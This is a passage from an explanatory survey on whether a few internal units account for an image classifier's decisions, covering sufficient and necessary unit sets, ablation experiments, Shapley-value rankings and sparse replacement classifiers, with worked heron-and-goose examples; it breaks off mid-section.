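# Whether a few internal units explain an image classifier's decision, and whether they can be read as rules

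## What does it mean for a few units to account for a class decision?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "heron", "goose" or "ski resort". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which process a picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numerical settings of this arithmetic, called weights, using a large set of labelled pictures. The set researchers use most often, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Between the pixels and the class name, a network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, and nobody specified beforehand what any of them should represent.

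Interpretability researchers try to find out what these intermediate numbers do. They have long hoped that only a few of them matter for any given class, so that a person could inspect those few and perhaps write the decision down as an if-then rule. This would be useful because a classifier can give right answers for bad reasons. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, point to skin lesion detectors that relied on spurious visual artefacts. A short list of the signals behind a diagnosis might expose such a fault. But "a few units account for the decision" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

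### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network processes a picture with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across it. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. This produces a map of numbers that are high where the local pattern matches the filter. Many networks then replace negative values with zero (ReLU), and each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. The VGG-16 scene classifier that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* has thirteen such layers. The last one has 512 filters, each of which produces a map of 14 by 14 positions.

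Networks differ in how they turn their last maps into class scores. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, averages each map into a single number, giving a vector of 2,048 features, and then applies one linear layer. VGG-16 passes its maps through three layers in which every output depends on every input.

A vision transformer's main layers use attention instead of sliding filters of this sort. The model ViT-B/16 cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. It adds one extra vector, the class token, and passes all of them through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. The final classifier takes only the class token, which holds 768 numbers.

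A unit is one internal signal of such a network. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define units broadly to include neurons, convolutional filters, directions in a layer's activations (fixed weighted combinations of neurons), and features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as separate components. Each of these yields a single number for a given input, except that a convolutional filter yields a whole map, which Bau and colleagues treat as one unit and switch off at all positions together. The definition excludes attention heads because they don't yield a single number.

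Some papers use "unit" differently. In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) look for small sets of filters in convolutional networks but small sets of patch tokens in transformers. A short list of tokens shows where in the picture the evidence lies, while a short list of features shows which signals carry it. The two counts are therefore not comparable, even when papers call both results a minimal set of units.

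The last step is the easiest to write down. Let $z_j$ be the activation of unit $j$ in the final feature vector, $w_{cj}$ the weight that links unit $j$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant for the class, the bias. The score of class $c$, its logit, is

$$F_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\, z_j$$

and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities that the network derives from the logits. What needs explaining is therefore the margin of the winning class over each rival $k$:

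$$F_c - F_k = (b_c - b_k) + \sum_j (w_{cj} - w_{kj})\, z_j$$

### A heron and a goose

Take a made-up classifier with four final units, two classes and no biases, and give it one photograph of a heron.

| Unit | Activation | Heron weight | Goose weight | Adds to heron logit | Adds to goose logit | Adds to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
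| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | | 8.3 | 7.7 | +0.6 |

The network classifies the image as a heron, with a logit of 8.3 against 7.7 for goose. Unit 2 adds 2 to the heron logit, the second-largest contribution in the table, but does nothing to separate heron from goose. A ranking of "important units" by contribution to the heron logit would still put it near the top. Units 3 and 4 favour goose.

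If we set every unit except unit 1 to zero, the logits become 6 and 4.5, and the answer is still "heron", with a wider margin than before. If we set only unit 1 to zero, the logits become 2.3 and 3.2, and the answer changes to "goose". So for this picture and these two classes, unit 1 is enough for the decision, and the decision also depends on it.

That conclusion holds only against goose. If we add a third class, "crane", whose only non-zero weight is 2.2, on unit 1, the full network still outputs "heron" (8.3 against 7.7 for goose and 6.6 for crane). But unit 1 on its own now gives "crane", 6.6 to 6. The smallest group that preserves "heron" is now units 1 and 2 together, so unit 2 is needed even though it was useless against goose. With a thousand classes, the winning class must outscore 999 others, and a unit can matter against only one of them.

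### Sufficient and necessary sets

A set of units is sufficient for a decision if removing all other units leaves the decision unchanged, and necessary if removing the set changes the decision. In the two-class example, unit 1 alone is both sufficient and necessary.

When units overlap, a unit can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. If the two-class network is given an exact duplicate of unit 1, with the same activation and weights, the logits rise to 14.3 and 12.2. Either copy alone is sufficient for "heron", by 6 to 4.5, but neither is necessary, because removing one restores the original network, which also outputs "heron". The output changes to "goose" only if both copies are removed.

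If we then halve the weights on both copies, the logits return to 8.3 and 7.7, and the network computes exactly the same function of the picture as the four-unit original. Each copy is still sufficient, but now removing either one makes the output "goose", by 5.45 to 5.3. So whether a single unit is necessary depends on how the weights are spread across units, and can differ between two networks with identical outputs.

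Trained networks contain such overlap. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes prunable units, which can be deleted without significantly changing the output, from redundant units, whose activations are a linear combination of those of other units in the layer. The paper shows by construction that a network can have either kind without the other. For example, duplicating a layer and giving the copies large weights that offset each other leaves the output unchanged and makes half of the units redundant, but deleting any one of them disrupts the output. Both kinds become more numerous as networks get wider, and in the image classifiers that Casper and colleagues trained, the random initial weights affected which kind a network developed.

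A decision may therefore have no single minimal set. Khadka and colleagues search for a 1-minimal set, which is a sufficient set from which no single unit can be removed without changing the prediction. Finding the smallest possible set is computationally intractable in general, and several 1-minimal sets may exist, of which their method returns one. They describe each unit in it as necessary, but explicitly mean necessary to that set. In the first duplicate example, each copy forms a 1-minimal set on its own, so each counts as necessary in this sense, although removing either one alone would not change the network's prediction.

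These papers do not make clear how often this happens in image classifiers, but evidence from small language models suggests that it is not a rare exception. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an exhaustive search for the smallest groups of neurons that flip a model's answer when the experimenter overwrites their activations. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the full candidate group flipped the answer, the search found at least two minimal groups with no neuron in common. This was much more common where the original answer had won narrowly (13 of 15 cases) than where it had won comfortably (4 of 13).

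Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, use a stricter notion of sufficiency, in which the chosen units, held at their present activations, must guarantee the class whatever values the remaining units take. Logicians call a minimal set of this kind a prime implicant. Suppose each activation in the heron example can lie between 0 and 4, and goose is the only rival. Holding unit 1 at 3 no longer suffices, because unit 3 at its maximum would take 3.2 off the margin and unit 4 another 0.8. The guarantee needs units 1, 3 and 4, because units 3 and 4 favour goose and must be held low.

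This version is much closer to what people usually mean by an if-then rule, but it is harder to obtain. It needs activations with a known upper limit, which ReLU does not provide. Hoarau and colleagues propose using a function that squeezes every activation into the range from 0 to 1, but concede that this may be impractical. The resulting set again depends on the order in which the search examines the units.

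### What it means to remove a unit

All of these definitions depend on what it means to "remove" a unit. The usual method is ablation, in which the experimenter overwrites a unit's output, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and checks the network's new prediction. Bau and colleagues set the output to zero without retraining the network. Khadka and colleagues do the same, and argue that zero is a natural reference value inside a network because it represents the absence of activation.

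Setting a unit's activation to zero is reasonable for units that follow a ReLU. It is less clearly reasonable where activations run both above and below zero, as in the final features of a vision transformer, because zero is then just another value in the middle of the range. A common alternative is to substitute the unit's average over many pictures. This tests the effect of the unit's particular value on this picture, whereas ablation to zero tests the effect of removing its signal altogether. The choice can reverse a finding. Suppose unit 1 averages 2.5 across the test pictures. Replacing its activation of 3 with 2.5 gives logits of 7.3 and 6.95, so the classifier still chooses heron. Unit 1 is therefore necessary under ablation to zero but not under ablation to the average.

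Retraining changes the question more drastically, because it tests whether the chosen units contain enough information to recognise the class, rather than whether the original network would make the same decision using only them. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked 20% of ResNet-50's final units at random, about 410, and trained a new linear classifier on only those units for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy came within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the full layer, and different random picks did about equally well. This is good evidence that the information is spread widely over the layer, but it does not show that the original final classifier, with its weights frozen, would make the same decisions without the other 80%. Showing that would require testing the frozen network with those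 units removed.

The effect of ablating several units also depends on where they are in the network. In ResNet-50's final layer, the units' contributions add up, as in the table above. In VGG-16's last layers, or in a transformer before its final block, removing one unit can change what another contributes, so the effect of removing several together may not equal the sum of their separate effects (an interaction).

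### One picture or a whole class

The heron example explains the decision on one photograph. A claim about herons in general is much broader, and Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, give figures for both kinds of claim. For each picture, they rank the final features by their contribution to the predicted class's logit. Starting from the biases, they add the contributions in that order until the predicted class has the highest logit. On the heron photograph, the procedure would stop after unit 1. A smaller set of features may be sufficient, because a feature can rank high even if it raises the logits of all rival classes just as much. Geng and colleagues applied the procedure to four networks, using roughly 1.2 million correctly classified ImageNet pictures for each.

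| Network | Final features | Active per picture (median) | Selected per picture (median) | Ever selected for a class (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 7 | 3 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 9 | 4 | 81 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 15 | 7 | 133 |

Here, a feature is "active" only if it was selected for at least one picture of the class and its activation in the current picture passes a threshold fitted for that class.

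In ViT-B/16, three features are typically enough for a single picture, while the pictures of one class together draw on 95. The larger figure somewhat overstates the spread, because it counts a feature even if it was selected for only one of more than a thousand pictures. In the median class, 16 features make up 80% of all selections. That is still several times more than three, so someone who saw only explanations of single pictures would think the classifier handles the class far more simply than it does. Wong and colleagues warn more generally that explanations of individual examples can mislead about a model's overall decision process.

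A whole class also needs a different measure, because the decision will survive on some pictures and not on others. Plain accuracy is uninformative here because, on a test set with 365 equally common scene types, a network that never answers "ski resort" is still right 99.7% of the time about whether a picture shows one. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to pictures of the class and pictures of everything else. A network that accepts 70% of the pictures of the class and rejects 90% of the others scores 80%, while one that never names the class scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. Bau and colleagues use this measure, and their network's score for ski resorts falls from 81.4% to 53.5% when they remove 20 of the 512 last-layer filters.

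### Four things called sparse

Researchers describe networks or explanations as "sparse" when something in them is few, and what that something is varies from paper to paper.

The units that account for a class decision may be the active ones. After a ReLU, many units in a layer have an activation of exactly zero and add nothing to any logit for that picture. But activity is a poor guide to influence. Geng and colleagues found a ViT-B/16 feature that passed its threshold in 78.1% of the pictures in one class but entered the selected set in only 10.0%.

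A few units may account for a class decision because the classifier gives every other unit zero weight for that class. Wong and colleagues replaced the final classifier of an ImageNet network with one that uses only 20 to 30 features per class, with a small loss of accuracy. The remaining features cannot affect the class's logit on any picture. This is a stronger property than inactivity, because a feature that is inactive on one picture may still affect the logit on another. It holds only for the new classifier, since the original had non-zero weights throughout.

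The few units may also be those with a large effect on the decision. The heron network is sparse only in this sense. All four of its units are active and all eight weights are nonzero, but one unit determines the decision. Geng and colleagues also use this sense in their per-picture figures.

Finally, the description may be short, as in the one-condition rule "If the activation of unit 1 exceeds 2, the answer is heron." A short rule can predict the output of a network with dense weights and dense activity if the network's units rise and fall together on the images being classified. A network with very few weights may still need a long rule, because a weighted sum of even ten numbers can't be expressed in a few yes-or-no conditions unless one weight dominates.

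### Three claims about the same few units

The standard measure of a rule is fidelity, the share of pictures on which the rule gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy instead compares answers with the true labels. A rule and a network that are each right on 80 pictures out of 100 may disagree on as many as 40, if they err on different ones. Casper and colleagues argue that a thinned network must match the original's accuracy to compute the same function, but that matching accuracy does not establish that it does. They therefore count the labels that stay unchanged after ablation.

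High fidelity still leaves open how the network arrives at its answers. In the two-class heron network the computation is known exactly. Heron beats goose when

$$z_1 > 1.6\, z_3 + 0.4\, z_4$$

For the photograph in the table, unit 1's activation must exceed 1.8, so a rule with its threshold at 2 gets the answer right. If unit 3's activation were 2 instead of 1, unit 1's would have to exceed 3.4. Unit 1's activation is only 3, so the network would answer "goose" while the rule would still answer "heron". The network therefore has no fixed threshold for unit 1. The rule could still reach 100% fidelity on a test set in which unit 3 happens to stay low whenever unit 1 is high.

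Three claims therefore need separate evidence. The first is that a few units suffice for a class, meaning that the network, with its weights frozen, still recognises the class when the experimenter ablates everything else. The second is that the units are necessary, meaning that recognition fails when only those units are ablated. The duplicate units show that sufficiency does not imply necessity. The third is that the network computes the class by the rule written over those units. Neither kind of ablation nor fidelity on ordinary pictures can establish this. It requires interventions where the rule and the network's arithmetic could give different answers, such as raising unit 3 while unit 1 stays above its threshold, to see whether the answer changes when the rule implies that it should not.

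## What happens to a class when its most important units are removed?

Researchers test whether a class depends on a few units by removing units from a trained network and checking which pictures it then gets wrong. Two studies from 2018 seemed to reach opposite conclusions, mainly because one averaged the loss of accuracy over all classes and the other looked at each class separately.

### The dispute over selective units

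Some units respond much more strongly to one class than to the rest, and it is natural to suppose that the network relies on them to recognise that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this. They gave each unit a selectivity score, which compares its mean activation on the class that excites it most with its mean activation on all the others:

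$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The experimenters then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's error on test images grew.

If selective units mattered more, the two numbers would rise together. In a small network for handwritten digits, they barely did, with a rank correlation of 0.095 on a scale from −1 to 1. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. The results were similar in a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining a network through its most selective units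 may be misleading, although they noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for simpler visual features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but recorded the loss of accuracy in each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. A unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is the average of 365 class accuracies, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only about 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

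Both papers found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity predicted the largest loss its removal caused in any single class. Given each unit's selectivity for every class, a simple classifier identified the hardest-hit class for 38% of the units in networks not used to train it. This is far better than chance with 365 classes, but still wrong for most units.

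Each class had only 200 test pictures, so the largest of the 365 losses will look sizeable partly by chance. In a control experiment in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's axes so that each new direction mixed many units. They then removed one direction at a time. Chance inflates the largest loss in this experiment too, but the losses were clearly smaller than those from removing real units. This suggests that information about particular classes is concentrated in individual units, at least in the late layers they tested.

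They then removed several units together, at each step adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on the chosen class. On average across classes, removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. They chose the units and measured the loss on the same validation pictures, which tends to exaggerate the loss.

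### Removing twenty units, and keeping only twenty

Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking units on training pictures and measuring the damage on pictures held out from training. They worked with the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they removed each filter on its own and ranked the filters by how much balanced accuracy fell. They then removed the top-ranked filters together. Finally, they kept only the top 20 and removed the rest of the layer.

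| Filters left in the last convolutional layer | Balanced accuracy, "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four filters respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across the 365 classes, removing each class's own top 20 filters lowered its balanced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, close to chance. Removing all the other filters instead lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

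This is strong evidence that the 20 filters are necessary as a group. The other 492 evidently contain no substitutes that the later layers, with their weights frozen, can use to recognise ski resorts. But the 20 filters also help the network recognise other scenes. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and complete failure on one of the 365 classes can lower it by at most 0.27 points, so more than half of the loss must have been on other scenes.

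We can't tell how thorough the damage is without knowing how the experimenters scored the two-way test. Bau and colleagues describe it as a balanced test of one class against all the others, but they don't state in their results or methods section what counts as a "yes". The network may answer "yes" when "ski resort" has the highest of the 365 logits. A score of 53.5% would then mean that it still names about 7% of ski resorts correctly, if false alarms are rare. For the other ski resorts, the correct logit may be only slightly lower than the logit for a similar scene. Alternatively, the network may answer "yes" when the ski resort logit passes a threshold that the experimenters refit after each ablation. Then 53.5% would mean that the logit barely distinguishes ski resorts from anything else, which is a much more complete loss.

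The evidence that the 20 filters are sufficient is weaker. With only those filters, the network names the right scene for 2.1% of pictures, so it can barely do its original task. In the intact network, the "ski resort" logit must exceed the logits of similar scenes, which depend partly on the other 492 filters. Removing those filters takes away much of the support for the similar scenes. If the highest logit decides, "ski resort" may then score highest even though its 20 filters might not have been enough against the similar scenes' original logits.

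Balanced accuracy can also make false alarms look less serious than they are. The validation set contains 100 ski resorts and 36,400 other scenes. A network that recognises 60.4% of the ski resorts and wrongly accepts 5% of the other scenes scores 77.7%, the figure in the table. Yet it would label about 1,820 other scenes as ski resorts, but only 60 real ones. Bau and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate, so this is only an illustration. They show that 20 filters preserve most of the network's ability to separate ski resorts from other scenes when both sides count equally, but not that those filters preserve the network's original choice among 365 classes.

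### Averaging over many removals

Bau and colleagues ranked each filter by the effect of removing it alone. This ranking can miss important units when units overlap. In the heron classifier with an exact duplicate of unit 1, both copies would score zero, because when either one is removed, the other compensates.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, address this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Imagine adding the units to an empty network one at a time, in random order, and recording how much performance changes when unit $i$ joins. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders. If $V(S)$ is the performance of the network when only the units in set $S$ are working, and $n$ is the number of units, this is

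$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

In the duplicate example, let performance be 1 if the network outputs "heron" and 0 otherwise, with a tie counted as 0. Whichever copy is added first changes the output to "heron", and the second copy adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of one half, and the other three units get zero. The scores now reflect that the copies matter, but they don't distinguish substitutes from units that are useful only together, since two units of that kind would also get one half each.

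The exact calculation is impossible for a large network, because the number of subsets doubles with every extra unit. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders in which to remove units. They stop following an order once so many units are missing that the network can no longer classify anything, and they take most of their samples for units whose place in the top 100 is uncertain. To remove a filter, they fix its output at its average over validation images.

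They applied the method to Inception-v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet with 17,216 filters before its final layer. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. We learn little from this about how the network recognises any particular class, because many of the most valuable filters are in the early layers, where they respond to simple properties such as colour and texture, and the network needs them for almost everything.

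To find filters that matter for one class, Ghorbani and Zou measured performance by the share of that class's pictures that the network recognises. They also excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the class "carousel", removing the top 10 remaining filters reduced accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing the same numbers of filters ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, left accuracy at 64% and 40%. In the four classes that they present in detail, removing 40 filters sharply reduced accuracy on the class, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

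These results support the claim that a few filters are necessary for a class, in a second architecture and with a ranking that accounts for overlap. They do not support the claim that those filters are sufficient, because the method deliberately leaves out the general-purpose filters that the class also needs. For example, a filter for diagonal stripes does little to help identify a zebra if the network can no longer detect edges or colours.

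A unit's Shapley value is negative when its presence makes performance worse on average. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to classify faces by gender, and it correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women's faces. Setting the filters with the most negative values to zero raised this to 81.9% and only slightly reduced performance on the original test set. Bau and colleagues also found that removing the least important filters can improve accuracy on a single class. A list of the units that support a class may therefore omit units that regularly count against it.

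### Lesions in a network trained without labels

The networks described so far all learned from labelled pictures, which might have pushed them to develop units for particular classes. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested a network that learned without labels. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet pictures to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture and to keep the components of its output from duplicating each other.

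They then used a procedure from brain imaging. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and used a statistical test to find units that reliably responded more to one category than to the others. Every layer contained such units. To measure recognition, they added a linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained only that classifier. Its baseline accuracy was 61.5%, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's five highest scores.

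Setting all the face-selective units to zero reduced accuracy severely on some classes and only a little on others. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected classes fell by 53.2 points on average. Removing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes using one set of pictures and measured the change in accuracy on another, so selection does not explain the contrast. When they removed random groups with the same number of units, the drop in accuracy did not vary meaningfully between classes.

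ImageNet has no "face" class, but several dog breeds depended on face units, as did "seat belt" and "cradle", whose pictures often contain people. The more strongly a class activated a group of units in the intact network, the more accuracy it tended to lose when they were removed. The correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57, so activation accounts for roughly a third of the variation in accuracy loss and is a useful but far from complete guide to which units a class depends on.

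The experiment is good evidence that specialised units can emerge without class labels and that classification then relies on them. It is weaker evidence that only a few units matter, because 35.7% of units in one late layer were selective for one of the four categories, and each lesion removed a category's units from many layers at once. However, Prince and colleagues found a similar correlation when they removed only the 1% most face-selective units in each layer, which suggests that the pattern of damage does not depend on removing so many units.

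### What ablation can get wrong

Ablating units by setting them to zero can produce combinations of activations that the later layers never received in training. The network may then fail because these inputs are unfamiliar, rather than because it lacks the information those units carried. Ghorbani and Zou use average values instead of zeros for a related reason, to preserve the average strength of the signal that the layer passes on.

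Morcos and colleagues found that, in CIFAR-10 networks, replacing units' activations with their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because many units are at zero for many pictures after a ReLU, so later layers often receive zeros but may rarely receive a constant moderate activation. Neither replacement is neutral, and a finding is more convincing if it holds under both.

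The random-removal controls partly address this worry. If disruption alone caused the damage, removing the same number of random units should hurt the class about as much, and in these experiments it did not. The controls are imperfect because important units may also have larger activations, in which case setting them to zero disturbs the later layers more. In tests of whether a few units are sufficient, disruption may instead make those units look less capable than they are. Bau and colleagues' network kept most of its balanced accuracy on ski resorts with only 20 filters left in a layer, despite any disruption from removing the other 96%.

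Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that results from removing single units can also mislead because units overlap, so others may take over. They cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who also found that selectivity did not predict the effect of removing one unit. When Amjad and colleagues removed several units together, however, they found signs that selective units were helpful.

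In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) divided the identity-selective units of a VGG-16 face-recognition network into those that responded to one person and those that responded to several. When they removed either group, separate classifiers fitted to each layer's activations could still tell 50 celebrities apart well. This shows that the information survived somewhere in the network, but the network's own output layer might not have been able to use it.

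Overlap between units mostly weakens conclusions that a unit is unimportant. A unit with no effect on its own may still matter in combination with others. The step-by-step search that Zhou and colleagues used can also miss such a unit, because removing only one of two exact copies has too little effect for the search to select it. The finding that recognition of ski resorts collapses without 20 particular filters still holds, though a smaller or different set might have the same effect.

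Leavitt and Morcos also object that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on it, so it cannot show whether the network could have learned the task just as well without a selective unit. To study that, they trained new networks with an added loss term that encouraged or discouraged selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the early stages of training. Both studies concern how networks learn, whereas explaining an existing classifier's answers requires measuring how much it relies on the units it has now.

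### How far the results depend on the layer and the training

The number of units a class depends on can vary by layer. Morcos and colleagues found that removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. Ghorbani and Zou found that filters important to a single class were more common in the deeper layers. Bau and colleagues' figure of 20 filters applies to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, and 20 may not be enough in every layer. Each of those 20 filters depends on earlier filters, most of which may also serve hundreds of other classes.

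Training methods also affect how much a class depends on single units. Zhou and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. When they applied it to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing single units from that layer did much less damage to individual classes, but removing units from the layer before it did more damage than it had without dropout. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also spread class information more widely across the units.

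Dropout does not necessarily eliminate a network's dependence on a few units. When Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet with dropout on its filters, the network coped better with the loss of its most valuable ones, but removing 30 of its 2,976 filters still destroyed its performance. This may be because, as Morcos and colleagues suggest, dropout encourages a network to make only enough copies of a signal to survive the proportion of units dropped in training.

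Heavy reliance on individual units may be a sign of a poor classifier. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as random units were removed. The researchers also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the same correctly labelled pictures. The five that performed best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that performed worst. These results concern overall accuracy when random units are removed, so they do not contradict the finding that particular classes depend on particular units.

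Nearly all of the networks in these experiments are convolutional and none is a vision transformer, so the results may not carry over to transformers. The counts by Geng and colleagues suggest that the relevant sets could be considerably larger in transformers, but those counts come from adding up contributions to a logit, not from removing a class's features to see whether recognition fails. A test comparable to the ski resort experiment would have to rank a transformer's units on training pictures, remove the top-ranked ones several layers before the output, and check the result on new pictures. It should also compare setting those units to zero with setting them to their averages, since zero is not a natural reference value for a transformer's activations.

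## How small can the final classifier be made?

Several research groups have kept a network's units and replaced the layers above them with a new classifier that connects each class to as few units as possible. Ablation, by contrast, removes units and leaves the network's weights unchanged. If the new classifier is nearly as accurate as the old one, a few units hold most of the information needed to recognise each class. The original network's decisions may not have depended on those units, however, and in the best-known experiment of this kind they mostly did not.

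### Fitting a sparse layer to fixed features

Wong and colleagues treat a network as a feature extractor followed by one linear layer. In ResNet-50 that layer has 2,048 weights for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or about two million in all. They froze the feature extractor, discarded the linear layer and fitted a new one with the elastic net, a statistical method that penalises weights for differing from zero. For a single output, it chooses the weights $\beta$ and a constant $\beta_0$ that minimise

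$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\left[(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right]$$

Here $X$ has one row for each of the $N$ pictures and one column for each feature, and $y$ holds the desired outputs. Each feature is rescaled to mean zero and variance one. The first term is the prediction error. For classification, a loss suited to class labels replaces the squared error, and the penalty stays the same.

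The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts of the penalty. The $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ part is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It grows at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless its feature reduces the error faster than the penalty grows. The squared part barely grows near zero, so it shrinks large weights without eliminating small ones.

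The squared part matters when features overlap. If the heron classifier had two exact copies of unit 1, the absolute-value part would be the same whether the weight was all on one copy or split between the two. The squared part is smallest when the weight is split equally. Wong and colleagues note that, in practice, strongly correlated features tend to enter the classifier together. The resulting list for a class may therefore contain near-duplicates and be longer than necessary.

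The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. If it is large enough, every weight is zero and only the constants remain. Wong and colleagues start there and lower $\lambda$ to a thousandth of that value in 100 steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next. The resulting series of classifiers, called the regularisation path, runs from a layer with all weights at zero towards a dense one. Existing software was too slow to do this on ImageNet, so they wrote a solver that computes the path in about six hours.

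The final classifier is the sparsest layer on the path with accuracy within 5% of the best on held-out training pictures. For ImageNet, this layer uses about 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features for each class. A stricter tolerance would give more features per class.

### How the original layer differs from its replacement

Wong and colleagues tested whether one could read off the largest weights in the original layer instead of fitting a new one. For each class, they measured accuracy using only the ten features with the largest weights, then using all the features except those ten. They ran both tests on the original layers and on the sparse replacements, for a standard ResNet-50, a wider version, and a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, in which the training pictures carry small alterations designed to mislead the network.

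| Network | Final layer | All its features | Only the top 10 per class | All except the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| ResNet-50 | Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Wide ResNet | Original | 77.07% | 72.42% | 48.75% |
| Wide ResNet | Sparse | 73.48% | 73.45% | 0.91% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | Original | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% |
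| ResNet-50, adversarial training | Sparse | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |

In the standard ResNet-50, the sparse layer loses only 2.5 points of accuracy with just its top ten features per class and 61 points without them, so those ten are close to sufficient and largely necessary. The original layer loses 16 points with only its top ten and 19 points without them, so its top ten are neither. It still classifies more than half of the images correctly using the other 2,038 features, which a person reading only the largest weights would ignore.

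The sparse layer is therefore a new classifier about as accurate as the old one, and its short lists describe only the new one. The two may disagree on individual pictures despite their similar accuracy.

Networks differ in how widely the original final layer spreads its evidence across features. In the wide ResNet, the original layer scores 72.42% with only its top ten features, compared with 77.07% with all of them, so the ten are close to sufficient. They are far from necessary, because the layer still scores 48.75% without them. In the adversarially trained network, the original layer does better without the top ten features than with only those ten, and even the sparse layer relies on more than ten features for many classes.

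### Why the ablation results looked more concentrated

These results seem to conflict with the finding that a scene classifier nearly stopped recognising ski resorts when it lost 20 of the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Bau and colleagues removed filters that feed into three more layers, whereas Wong and colleagues cut connections in the final linear layer, which computes the logits directly from the features.

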